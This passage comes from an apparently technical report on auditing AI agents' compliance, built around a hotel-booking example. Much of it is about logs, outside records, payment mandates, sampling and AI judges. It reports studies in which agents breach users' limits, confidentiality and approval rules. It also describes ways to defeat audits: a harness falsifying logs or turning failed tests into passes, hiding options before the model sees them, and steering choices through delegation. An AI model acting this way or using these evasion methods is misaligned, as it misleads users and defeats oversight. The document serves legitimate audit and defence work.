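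The result assumes that the provider never invents an entry, but it would still hold without that assumption, because an auditor could then rely on the log even less. The requirement that the auditor's rule never be wrong is more debatable. Financial auditors check samples and tolerate small errors, an approach that Zhao and colleagues don't consider. A regulator who has inspected a provider's code and interviewed its engineers might reasonably give its log some weight, but that weight would come from the inspection, and a longer hash chain would not increase it.

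Remote attestation could partly automate such an inspection. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe it as a way to attach evidence to a record, showing what software was running and how it was configured when the action took place. If the approved software copies every search result into the log, the provider would have to change the software to drop F, and the attestation should reveal the change. Attestation would not reveal a search that the agent ran from another machine.

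Despite the proof, the provider's own log can still be good evidence against the provider. A single record of a booking that clearly broke the policy disproves a claim of full compliance, even if other records are missing.

### Tests with false logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a hash chain protects against false logs. They modified a harness for coding agents, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and writes the log. In 14 runs, the harness left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness kept a hash chain over its log, and the chain was valid in all 28 runs. A second log, kept outside the harness, revealed all 28 faults.

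The test was easy for the outside log because the researchers knew exactly what they had falsified. The hash chain could not have passed, since it protects false entries as well as true ones. The result is best read as showing that this gap exists, not as measuring how often it matters.

Better evidence that it matters comes from software that the researchers did not modify. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply without logging either the reply or the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, it rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models. The resulting logs contained no false entries and no sign of a gap. A hotel agent with the same flaw might not log the model's attempt to search a second marketplace.

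The researchers also examined the code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, which lets the software add entries but not change old ones, and one of these had a checksum. The researchers used a language model to make these judgements, and a model from another company gave the same result for 15 of the 16 frameworks.

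Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether someone has altered a log. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 logs and asked language models and people whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs, but also 42 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the originals.

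A program with access to the outside log did much better. It compared the two logs, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as an addition or a change. It found 109 of the alterations in a set of 115 altered logs that the researchers had not used to develop the rules.

False alarms are harder to judge in that test because the program needs a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. It flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs with the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, but only one after more were added. In a later test with all the rules fixed beforehand, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

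In the experiment most relevant to hotel F, the harness deceived the model as well. In 14 runs, it changed the result of any failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the outside log. A copy of the model's messages therefore contained the same false result. But the outside log also recorded how each test program ended, which revealed the deception in all 11 runs in which a test failed.

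A provider could do something similar by removing F from the search results before the model receives them. The model would then choose among the other five hotels, and a copy of its messages would match the provider's log. Only a record of the results as they arrived from the marketplace would include F.

These results may not fully apply to shopping. The study covered only five coding harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes. Much of its evidence also came from programs and files on a machine that the researchers controlled, while the most important evidence about an agent that books hotels is on other companies' servers.

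The outside log is also weak evidence if the provider can rewrite it. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model company's own copies of 708 model calls, which matched the outside log exactly. For the Lisbon booking, such copies would be independent only if the provider had not trained and hosted the model itself.

### Which outside records include the rejected hotels

Several companies handle parts of the Lisbon booking, and each could keep a record of its part. Most of these records would show the purchase, but few would include the agent's choice of tools and counterparties.

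| Record | What it would contain | Would it include F? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway, a server that all tool calls pass through | The agent's query and the full response | Yes, if it stores responses | Not independent if the provider runs it |
| Marketplace | The query and the hotels it returned | Yes | Covers only its own searches |
| Model company | The text that the model received and wrote | Only if F reached the model | May be the same company as the provider |
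| Payment processor | The payee, amount and time | No | Shows nothing about the search |
| Authorization server | The permission for this payee, amount and dates | No | Shows nothing about the search |

A gateway run by another company is the best of these because it can record results from every marketplace the agent searches. The agent must be unable to bypass it. In the runs that Dai and colleagues used for their cleaner test, the only route out of the agent's network was through the logging program, and the harness had no permission to write to the outside log. No outside connection bypassed the logging program in any of the 84 runs. A provider could confine its hotel agent in the same way.

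A gateway that receives every search also collects a lot of information about users' travel. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second record keep only the fields the auditor's rule requires, and that access and retention be limited. For the Lisbon policy, the gateway would need the hotel data but not the user's name. The extra storage may be modest. In Dai and colleagues' cleaner test, the outside log as stored was 2.78 times the size of the logs it checked, but it needed to be only 1.08 times their size.

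If no gateway exists, the marketplace's log is the next best source. The marketplace may have its own reasons to favour C and may not want to embarrass a provider that sends it customers. But the marketplace and the provider would have to falsify their records in the same way to hide F from an auditor who asks both.

The marketplace could also send a signature with each list of results. The provider would store both, and could not remove F without invalidating the signature. The marketplace would then not need to keep every list itself. A dishonest provider could still throw away the signed list and search again until F was sold out. If the marketplace numbered the lists it sent to each agent, a missing number would reveal the discarded list.

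An auditor cannot learn F from the records of the payment processor and the authorization server, but can use them to check the provider's records for coverage, meaning that every relevant action, here every booking, is recorded. If the processor has 1,000 payments from the agent and the provider has 990 choice records, at least ten bookings have no choice record. The auditor can then use the gateway's log to check whether the 990 records list all the hotels. The provider must disclose every processor it uses, or the payment count will be too low.

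An outside record may not show who took an action. In a worked example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's email gateway shows four messages from an agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. A marketplace has the same problem if the Lisbon user sometimes searches for hotels herself from the account her agent uses. The agent therefore needs its own identifier in the marketplace's records.

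### Bookings that pass through several agents

The search becomes harder to trace when the provider's agent hands part of the work to another agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping separate graphs for authority, traced from the user through the companies and agents that act for her, and for information, traced from its source to the decision it influenced. A record of who authorised the booking belongs in the authority graph, and the search results that led the agent to C belong in the information graph.

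The linked records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose mainly cover authority. An outside service records the request that it actually received, without relying on the agent's account of it. There are four types of record:

- interaction records, for the user's requests and approvals
- action records, for calls to tools and services
- delegation records, for authority that one party passes to another
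- authorization transition records, for changes in permission over time

If the provider's agent asked a marketplace's agent to find and reserve a hotel, the delegation record might look like this, with field names from their draft:

```json
{
  "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "lisbon-0412",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:14:05Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": {"type": "agent", "id": "booking-agent"},
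  "delegatee": {"type": "agent", "id": "marketplace-agent"},
  "scope": ["hotel.search", "hotel.reserve"],
  "constraints": {"expires_at": "2026-10-05T09:45:00Z"}
}
```

Every record of the booking has the same `trace_id`, whichever company writes the record. The `parent_id` points to the event that led to this one, in this case the user's request. An auditor can follow the `parent_id` links from the reservation back to the user.

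The links do not guarantee that anyone recorded the hotels. Suppose the marketplace's agent finds all six hotels but returns only C. The provider's log then lists only C, and the policy selects it as the only eligible hotel. The provider has omitted nothing it received, but the marketplace made the real choice. A provider could use this arrangement to comply formally with its policy while a partner steers users toward particular hotels.

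The simplest remedy is for the provider to delegate only the search, require the marketplace's agent to return every hotel it found, and choose the hotel itself. If the marketplace's agent has to choose, the provider could add the policy version to the delegation record's constraints and ask for a full choice record in return. The only constraint in the draft's sample delegation record is an expiry time.

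Other parties also need to know that an agent has the authority it claims. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by South and others that argues for authenticated delegation, which lets anyone dealing with an agent verify who authorised it. In the Lisbon booking, the user might authorise her agent to spend up to €360 over the two nights. The agent could pass on permission to reserve one room within that limit, but not to spend more or book a flight. Hotel C could verify each permission, back to the user, before accepting the reservation.

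This would help C show that the booking was authorised, but it would not help the user learn why her agent chose C, because every agent in the chain could have ignored F without exceeding its authority.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also accept that their architecture cannot handle a service that refuses to keep records, or collusion among all the parties. One version lets each agent's operator store its own records and send copies to the other agent. This requires more trust in the operators than an independent store would, but the other agent's copy would make later changes easier to detect.

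### What a signed payment mandate proves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) produces signed evidence of what an agent had permission to buy. One signed document, the Checkout Mandate, authorises a particular purchase, and another, the Payment Mandate, authorises the payment for it. Google announced AP2 in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, has since taken over standardising it.

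According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase that the user approves herself works roughly as follows:

1. Hotel C signs the details of the booking, including the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and ties them to C's signed details with a hash.
3. An approval screen shows the purchase to the user and obtains a signature. The screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
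4. The company that supplies the payment credentials checks the Payment Mandate, and the hotel checks the Checkout Mandate.
5. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If C charged €390 after signing a price of €290, the user would have strong evidence against it. If the agent replaced C with another hotel after she approved, the hashes would no longer match.

The user can also let the agent buy without her by approving "open" mandates, which contain limits such as a maximum amount and a list of allowed sellers. When the agent finds a purchase that fits, it signs the final mandates with its own key, and the hotel and the payment companies check them against her limits. AP2 does not yet cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another, so it would not fully cover a purchase that the provider's agent delegated to the marketplace's agent.

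The evidence is spread across several companies, so the provider would find it hard to change later. The hotel can hold the Checkout Mandate, while the payment processor, the card network and the supplier of the payment credentials can hold the Payment Mandate. But AP2 does not set retention periods, and an auditor has no standard way to retrieve the documents from these companies.

All of this would work even if the booking broke the selection policy. Suppose the provider's agent hides hotel F, and the user approves hotel C for €290. C's signature is genuine, the hashes match and the receipts confirm the payment. AP2 treats verified mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. Here they show that the user saw C, but not that a better hotel was hidden from her. The mandate fields in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* include the payee, the amount and the payment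 method, but there is no field for the rejected options, the reason for the choice or a commission.

The agent has more opportunity to steer a purchase when the user is not present, because it prepares the open mandates that she approves, including the list of allowed sellers. It could list three hotels that pay commission and leave out F, and she would then be approving a list that already favoured the provider. To protect her privacy, the agent shows each company only the parts of a mandate which that company needs, so C's copy might not show which other hotels were on the list.

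An auditor also has to find out whose key signed the approval. In one arrangement that AP2 permits, the provider's key replaces the user's. One company may also fill several or all of the protocol's roles. If the provider runs the approval screen and signs for the user, the mandate is mostly the provider's own claim that the user agreed. A signature from a key on the user's phone would be much better evidence.

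Mandates would be more useful for checking choices if the agent put a hash of its choice record in them. The hotel or the payment companies would then receive a checkpoint before the money moved, so the provider could not rewrite the list of hotels once the user complained. But if F was missing from the list when the agent paid, the hash would only confirm the incomplete list, and the auditor would still need the search results from the marketplace or an independent gateway.

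## Checking a compliance claim against the records

Suppose the provider claims that every hotel booking its agent made in the last quarter of 2026 complied with the selection policy. To check this, an auditor has the provider's choice records, the payment processor's list of payments and, for many searches, the marketplace's copy of the results. She should settle what the claim means before opening these records. Then she can reconcile the provider's log with the independent records, rerun the policy on each set of hotels and give a verdict.

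### Fixing the claim

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if four things are fixed in advance and the auditor can obtain the records. They took the idea from ISAE 3000, an international standard under which accountants ask, before accepting an engagement, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. For the hotel agent, the four might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
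|---|---|
| Policy and version | Hotel selection policy, version 7, in force all quarter |
| Actions and period | Every hotel booking the agent paid for from 1 October to 31 December 2026, including bookings that users later cancelled |
| Records and their writers | Choice records (provider), payments (processor), search results (marketplaces), grants (authorisation server) |
| Decision rule | One of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable |

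The order matters because almost every entry can be disputed once the results are in. A provider with 40 bad bookings might say that the users cancelled them, so they never counted, or that a newer version of the policy already applied. Either argument could be reasonable, but nobody could tell whether the provider would have made it about 40 good bookings.

A claim usually gets narrower when someone writes it in a form that can be audited. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm says that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments, sent by one agent in one month, under one version of a policy. The firm should publish the narrow version next to the verdict, or readers will assume that the auditor checked the broad one. A claim such as "our agent is safe" can't be checked against the records, because it specifies no policy, period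 or evidence.

### Three verdicts

The records contradict a claim that every action complied if they establish that at least one authenticated action within its scope broke the policy. They support the claim if every recorded action in scope complied and there is evidence that none is missing. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record she would have needed.

One proven violation is enough to disprove a claim that the agent followed the policy on every booking, however many other bookings complied. To support the claim, the records must show no violations and cover every booking, because the provider's own log cannot rule out a violation that nobody recorded.

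Some violations are omissions, such as making a booking without the user's confirmation. To prove one, the auditor needs a complete log of confirmations for the relevant period. If the log has a gap, the user may have confirmed the booking and the record may have been lost.

A provider with something to hide can benefit from an undecidable verdict. If it loses the record of a bad booking, a claim that the record would have contradicted becomes undecidable. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information, but they recommend reporting a lost log as a separate failure. A regulator or business customer could go further and penalise the loss.

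### A click and a grant

Zhao and colleagues apply the verdicts to the firm's emails, using records they made up for teaching. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway each keep a log.

The first email complied, and its entries in all three logs match. The server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email three seconds later, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient a second after that.

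For the second email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface but no grant. The gateway delivered it, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no matching grant. This one email contradicts the firm's claim about the whole month.

The third email is undecidable because its entry lists no grant and the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The fourth email, which only the gateway recorded, is also undecidable because a person may have sent it from the agent's account.

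The apparent click to confirm the second email does not change the verdict, because the agent's own interface wrote that entry, and a software fault or a dishonest operator could produce the same one without any click. A grant comes from a server that the agent does not control. It exists before the email goes out and names the recipient and the file, so an auditor can compare it with what the gateway delivered.

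The verdict means only that the policy required a grant and there was none. The person may still have wanted the email sent, and neither record shows what she understood when she approved. Requiring grants need not mean interrupting the user every time, because the firm's policy lets one grant cover a batch of documents for one recipient.

Under the hotel policy, a hotel that pays commission "needs the user's confirmation", but the policy doesn't specify whether a click is enough. The provider should specify this in the policy. If the policy requires a grant, the auditor can check the Lisbon booking by comparing grant g-118 with the payment of €290 to Hotel C.

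### Reconciling 12,000 payments with 11,940 records

The payment processor shows 12,000 bookings for the quarter, and the provider's log has 11,940. The auditor matches them one by one, using the booking number, payee and amount. She checks the payments for bookings that the provider did not log, and the log for bookings that never took place. She needs both checks because the totals can hide mismatches. The difference would still be 60 if 100 payments had no log entry and 40 log entries had no payment.

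In this case every record has a payment, but 60 payments have no record. The logging service may have been down for an hour, or the agent may have paid twice when a payment timed out. The payment times and payees can help her work out what happened. If all 60 payments fall within the same hour, an outage is plausible. If 45 of the 60 went to hotels that pay commission, while such hotels make up only a fifth of the logged bookings, a random failure is a poor explanation.

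If the 60 payments remain unexplained, the claim that every booking complied is not supported, because any of those bookings could have broken the policy. But the lack of an explanation doesn't show that any of them did. The auditor can ask the marketplaces for the search results behind these payments and check the bookings separately.

The log covers 99.5 per cent of the bookings, but the auditor cannot assume that the missing 60 resemble the rest, because a dishonest provider would most want to leave out the bookings that broke the policy.

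### Rerunning the policy

The ranking rule and the user's limits fit into a short program. It uses the field names from the choice record, with prices in euros and ratings in tenths:

```python
def policy_choice(hotels, max_eur, max_km):
    order = lambda h: (h["eur"], -h["rating"], h["km"])
    eligible = [h for h in hotels
                if h["eur"] <= max_eur and h["km"] <= max_km
                and h["rating"] >= 40 and h["refund_until"]]
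    if not eligible:
        return None
    cheapest = min(eligible, key=order)
    upgrades = [h for h in eligible
                if 100 * h["eur"] <= 103 * cheapest["eur"]
                and h["rating"] >= cheapest["rating"] + 3]
    return min(upgrades or [cheapest], key=order)
```

Given the five recorded hotels, the program returns C. With the missing Hotel F added, it returns F.

For each booking, the auditor compares the program's answer with the hotel the agent selected and the hotel it paid. If that hotel pays commission, she also looks for the confirmation. A mismatch alone doesn't establish a violation, because the user may have refused the first choice or given an instruction that replaced one of the rules. The record should show if either happened. If a field the program needs is missing, the booking is undecidable.

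A program can run this check on all 11,940 bookings in seconds. Even if they all pass, it cannot detect a misread refund date or a hotel missing from the record.

To find errors like these, someone has to get the marketplace's copy of the search, read the listings and compare the user's words with the recorded limits. At 20 minutes a booking, checking the whole log would take nearly 4,000 hours, and checking a sample of 300 bookings would take 100.

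### What a clean sample of 300 proves

Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the logged bookings at random and finds no violation. If a share $p$ of all logged bookings broke the policy, the chance of a clean sample of size $n$ is about $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a sample of 300 bookings, the upper bound is about 1 per cent, or roughly 119 of the 11,940. If more than 119 bookings had broken the policy, the chance of finding no violations in the sample would be less than 1 in 20.

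A clean sample of 300 bookings cannot show that every booking followed the policy, because it is compatible both with no violations and with a few. It can support the weaker claim that at most 1 per cent of the logged bookings broke the policy, if the provider and the auditor agreed on that claim before she drew the sample. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent would require a clean sample of about 3,000 bookings. A single violation among the 300 would contradict the claim about every booking and raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

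The bound does not cover the 60 payments without a record. If all of them broke the policy, along with 119 of the logged bookings, the total would be 179 of 12,000, or about 1.5 per cent. The violation rate in a small group of users could also be much higher than the bound. If one company's staff made 240 of the bookings, the sample would contain about six of them, and finding no violations in those six would not rule out a rate of 39 per cent within that group.

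The calculation also assumes that the reviewers catch every violation in the sample. If they miss half, the bound doubles. The auditor also has to choose the sample herself, after the provider has given a third party a checkpoint of the whole log. Otherwise the provider could alter the 300 records before she reads them.

A single error disproves a claim about every booking, so a provider whose agent makes thousands of bookings a quarter would do better to claim a maximum error rate.

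### Grading the records

Compliance claims are much easier to check against some logs than others. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) grades an agent's records on five dimensions, each with its own measures.

| Dimension | What the auditor needs to establish | Measures | Example from the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields that survive | 11,940 of 12,000 bookings |
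| Lifecycle coverage | The context, including retries, refusals and approvals | Share of phases recorded; size of the gaps | Whether the user refused another hotel before she accepted C |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay before a violation can be found | Whether the record includes refund terms |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused the action | Share of actions with a full chain back to the user; average length of the chain recovered | Whether the provider's agent or the marketplace's agent dropped Hotel F |
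| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have changed the record | Four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained, signed; time needed to verify | Top level if the provider signs its log, even with 60 bookings missing |

They consider an agent auditable only if it reaches a minimum score on all five, so a signed log cannot make up for missing refund terms. They don't say what the minimums should be. An average can also hide an important gap. A record with 19 of 20 necessary fields scores 95 per cent, but if the missing field is the list of hotels, the auditor cannot rerun the policy.

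Their measurements come from three studies, all using tools they built. In the first, a program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This is indirect evidence, since a security flaw is not the same as a gap in a log. The scanner can also raise many false alarms. A later version produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and then classed 615 of them as probably false.

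The second study is more useful to a provider. A program intercepted each tool call, checked it against a policy and wrote a signed record before the call went ahead. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, which would come to less than two minutes over 12,000 payments, so a provider could hardly argue that checking and logging every payment would slow its agent down much. The program blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls.

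The third study tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. Each agent in a group left a hidden statistical signal in the text it wrote, which the researchers used to correctly attribute 82 to 87 per cent of the text. The method can help show which agent wrote a misleading message, but it cannot recover a deleted list of hotels. Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a deployed agent from start to finish, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested their verdicts on a deployed agent.

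### Turning duties into log events

An agent can follow the provider's policy and still serve the user badly. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests whether software can also check the duties that agency law imposes on human agents. In its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent negotiates for a simulated user over matters such as refunds, medical bills and hotel disputes. The user sets one amount that the agent may accept without asking and another that it must never go beyond. The agent must ask the user about anything in between.

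Liu turned five duties into events that a program can find in the log:

| Duty | Event in the log | Equivalent for a hotel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent agrees to terms worse than the user's current limit | It pays €185 a night |
| Obedience to authority | It accepts an offer in the ask-first range, or shares a protected document, without approval | It books C without asking about the commission |
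| Confidentiality | It tells the other side a sensitive fact, a weakness such as a deadline, or the user's limit | It tells the hotel that she would pay €180 |
| Candour | It asks the user to approve an amount that the other side has not offered | It asks her to approve €135 for a €145 room |
| Diligence | It fails to escalate when an institution refuses to move | It drops a refund request after the first refusal |

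An episode counts as a "faithful success" if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu reports candour and diligence separately.

In one benchmark, 17 models that anyone can download each attempted 1,435 scenarios. Their rates of faithful success ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. A simple program written with some knowledge of the benchmark reached 92 per cent, so the low scores don't come from impossible tasks. Of the 13,755 agreements the models made, 48 per cent breached at least one of the three duties.

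The models were better at respecting the user's limit than at keeping it secret. Depending on the model, they agreed to something beyond the limit in 1 to 26 per cent of episodes but revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent. Authority breaches occurred in 2 to 23 per cent. When an institution stonewalled, the models escalated just over half the time, and one model asked its user to approve an amount nobody had offered in 27 per cent of episodes.

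The simple program normally got its user 70 per cent of the possible gain, but it got her nothing once Liu added a sentence stating her limit. This is a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly her limit as soon as it had that information.

In a test with one model, code prevented some breaches better than instructions did. A program that checked binding steps cut authority breaches from 12 to 2 per cent of episodes but did nothing to stop disclosures. A checklist of the model's duties left its rate of faithful success at 30 per cent.

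Liu's loyalty check is narrow. An agent that books a €172 hotel for the commission and passes over a better one at €149 would pass it, since €172 is below the limit of €180. A second measure, the surplus, is more revealing. If $v$ is the price the agent got, $r$ the user's limit and $v^*$ the best price available, then:

$$\text{surplus} = \frac{v - r}{v^* - r} = \frac{172 - 180}{149 - 180} \approx 0.26$$

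The agent got the user about a quarter of the possible saving, though there may be a good reason for a low figure, such as a quieter room.

Liu's results also call for caution because the users and their conversations are synthetic and he tested no leading commercial model. His program finds disclosures by searching for distinctive words and figures, so it misses paraphrases. He has not checked its results by hand. He also tightened two definitions after seeing early test results, though this reduced the number of breaches and barely changed the ranking.

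### AI judges for rules that need judgement

An auditor cannot check some rules by searching the records for a field or figure. Suppose the hotel policy also said that the agent must not mislead the user about a hotel. The cheapest way to check 11,940 descriptions is to have another language model read each record and mark it pass or fail. Before relying on this model as a judge, the auditor needs to know how many violations it misses and how many compliant bookings it flags.

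Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared AI and human judgments of agents doing simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents handled 2,160 conversations, and two people labelled 120 of them. The main AI judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same answer 98.2 per cent of the time when it judged a conversation twice. But Im estimates that in 39.9 per cent of all conversations it passed work that people would have failed. The opposite error occurred in 1.8 per cent.

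In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed the database when the policy forbade it, for instance by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed all 11, even when the policy was added to its instructions. A simple rule caught all of them by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the agent made one. The rule works only if someone specifies in advance which requests should lead to a change, and it cannot check whether a permitted change was correct.

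A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 when it did not have the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged fully correct, so an auditor who used it would make many false accusations.

Part of the difficulty comes from the rules themselves. The two human labellers initially agreed on policy compliance in only 65 per cent of conversations, and in 74 per cent after they met to align their criteria. No automatic method did better on this question than answering "compliant" every time. The human labels are also open to doubt, because one labeller was Im and the other was a colleague.

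When violations are rare, a judge can agree with human labels on most runs and still miss most of the violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared a committee of three language models with human labels on 30 runs from a benchmark called ClawsBench. The committee found only one of the five runs that contained violations. It agreed with the labels on 24 runs overall, while a judge that passed every run would have agreed on 25.

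Other judges wrongly flag many compliant cases. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge caught 61 of 62 breaches of confidentiality but also flagged 95 cases that were fine. It caught 55 of 64 breaches of authorisation, with 26 false alarms. The choice of model can matter even more than the type of rule. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge flagged no clean runs, while a judge of the same kind built on a smaller model flagged all of them.

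An auditor therefore cannot apply a judge's error rates from a published test to a hotel agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these rates can depend on the conversations the judge reads, so they may not carry over from one agent to another. It recommends having people check a random sample from the agent under audit.

With error rates from such a sample, the auditor can correct the judge's result. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined judges of transaction agents in real use, argues that a judge's measured miss rate should change the reported quality figure, not just appear beside it. Let $f$ be the share of bookings that the judge flags, $s$ the share of real violations that it catches, and $b$ the share of good bookings that it wrongly flags. The estimated share of violations is then:

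$$p = \frac{f - b}{s - b}$$

If the judge flags 2 per cent of bookings, catches a fifth of violations and never raises a false alarm, about 10 per cent of bookings broke the rule. If it wrongly flags just 1 per cent of good bookings, the estimate falls to about 5 per cent. Small errors in measuring the judge's accuracy can therefore change the estimate a great deal. If this judge, rather than people, had reviewed the 300 sampled bookings and found no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 5 per cent, or nearly 600 bookings.

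Providers can rely less on judges by writing rules that ordinary code can test. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment for flight-booking agents with 20 rules, 16 of which code could check. One of the other four required the customer's explicit confirmation, which a provider that logs grants could check without a judge.

Where a judge is unavoidable, it needs the whole record. Im also tested a model that approved or rejected an agent's actions before they took effect. The model received only the first 800 characters of each message, to save space. In one conversation, an order's status began at character 950, so the model could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. A hotel's refund terms could easily appear that late in a listing.

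For the rule about misleading descriptions, the auditor could use the judge to sort the bookings and have people check its work. Suppose the judge flags 240 of the 11,940 bookings and passes the other 11,700. People read all 240, plus 150 chosen at random from those it passed, and find three violations among the 150. This suggests the judge missed about 234 violations, though the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 670. Any one of the three is enough to contradict the claim that every booking complied.

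## Testing the agent's preferences in controlled choices

A choice record shows what the agent chose, but not what caused the choice. Suppose the auditor finds that the agent booked the first hotel in the search results 70 per cent of the time. The agent may favour whatever comes first. But if the marketplace lists the cheapest and best-rated hotels first, an agent that ignored the order would also book the first hotel most of the time. More records of the same type would not distinguish between these explanations, because the best hotels would be listed first in those too.

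A paired test can distinguish the two explanations by giving the agent the same choice twice with one feature changed. The tester sends the Lisbon request with the same five hotels, once with Hotel C at the top and once with it at the bottom. She can also swap two hotels' names, reword a description without changing the facts, or put a well-known chain's brand on an independent hotel.

If the eligibility and ranking rules run as ordinary code, the order of the list can't affect the choice, and the agent should pick C every time. If it picks A even once, something is wrong; perhaps the model never received the policy. If the policy lets the model choose between A and C, some variation is normal, and she needs many runs to see whether changing an option's position or name changes how often the agent picks it.

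### Designing a paired test

The tester should present the options in every order equally often, and should also record which position won. An agent that always takes the first of two hotels will pick each of them half the time, so the total makes it look indifferent, as Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out. The split by order reveals the habit:

| Agent | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when C is first | Total for A |
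|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first hotel | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Has no preference | About 50 of 100 | About 50 of 100 | About 100 of 200 |
| Always prefers A | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 200 of 200 |

Some agents read a screenshot on which software has numbered the items. The first item is usually number 1, so a preference for the top of the page looks the same as a preference for that number. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) describes this problem for images of shop shelves and varies labels and positions separately. Testers of browser agents should do the same.

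The selection rate is also a poor measure of how strong a preference is once the agent picks the same option nearly every time. Buecheler and colleagues measure the strength in money by taking two matched products, adding a marketing phrase to one, and raising its price in steps, up to 26 per cent, until the model chooses it only half the time. The same method would work for a brand name. If two hotels differ only in brand, and the agent picks the famous chain half the time when it costs €153 a night and the other costs €142, the name is worth about €11 a night to the agent. This figure is easier to weigh than a selection rate because it is roughly how much the user could overpay.

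### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the agent picks C in 50 per cent of runs when C is second in the list, and the tester wants to detect a rise to 55 per cent when C is first. The number of runs she needs in each arm (each version of the list) is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when position has no effect. The test is two-sided because the rate could also fall. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 per cent power).

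| Rise to detect | Runs per arm | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | About 9,800 | About 19,600 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,560 | About 3,120 |
| 50% to 60% | About 385 | About 770 |
| 50% to 70% | About 90 | About 180 |

If C won 780 of 1,560 runs when placed second and 858 of 1,560 when placed first, the estimated effect would be 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.5 to 8.5. With only 20 runs of each version, this effect could not have been distinguished from chance.

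The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester repeats one Lisbon request 1,560 times, she learns a lot about that request but little about bookings in general. It is better to use many requests and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between them. Buecheler and colleagues do this with their product pairs, but warn that their intervals may be too narrow because they have only six pairs.

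She should also decide in advance which features to test. If she tests position, name, description and brand in ten cities, she runs 40 tests and can expect two false alarms even if the agent has no preferences.

### BiasBusters

The most detailed test of how models choose tools is in *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built ten clusters of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, from RapidAPI, a marketplace for software services. A program grouped tools with similar descriptions, GPT-4 removed any that did a different job, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. For each cluster, GPT-4 then wrote 100 requests that all five tools could answer, and the researchers reviewed those too.

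Each model received every request five times. The list rotated by one place each time, so every tool came first once. If a model had no preference, each tool and each position would win a fifth of the runs. The researchers measured how far the actual shares were from that even split:

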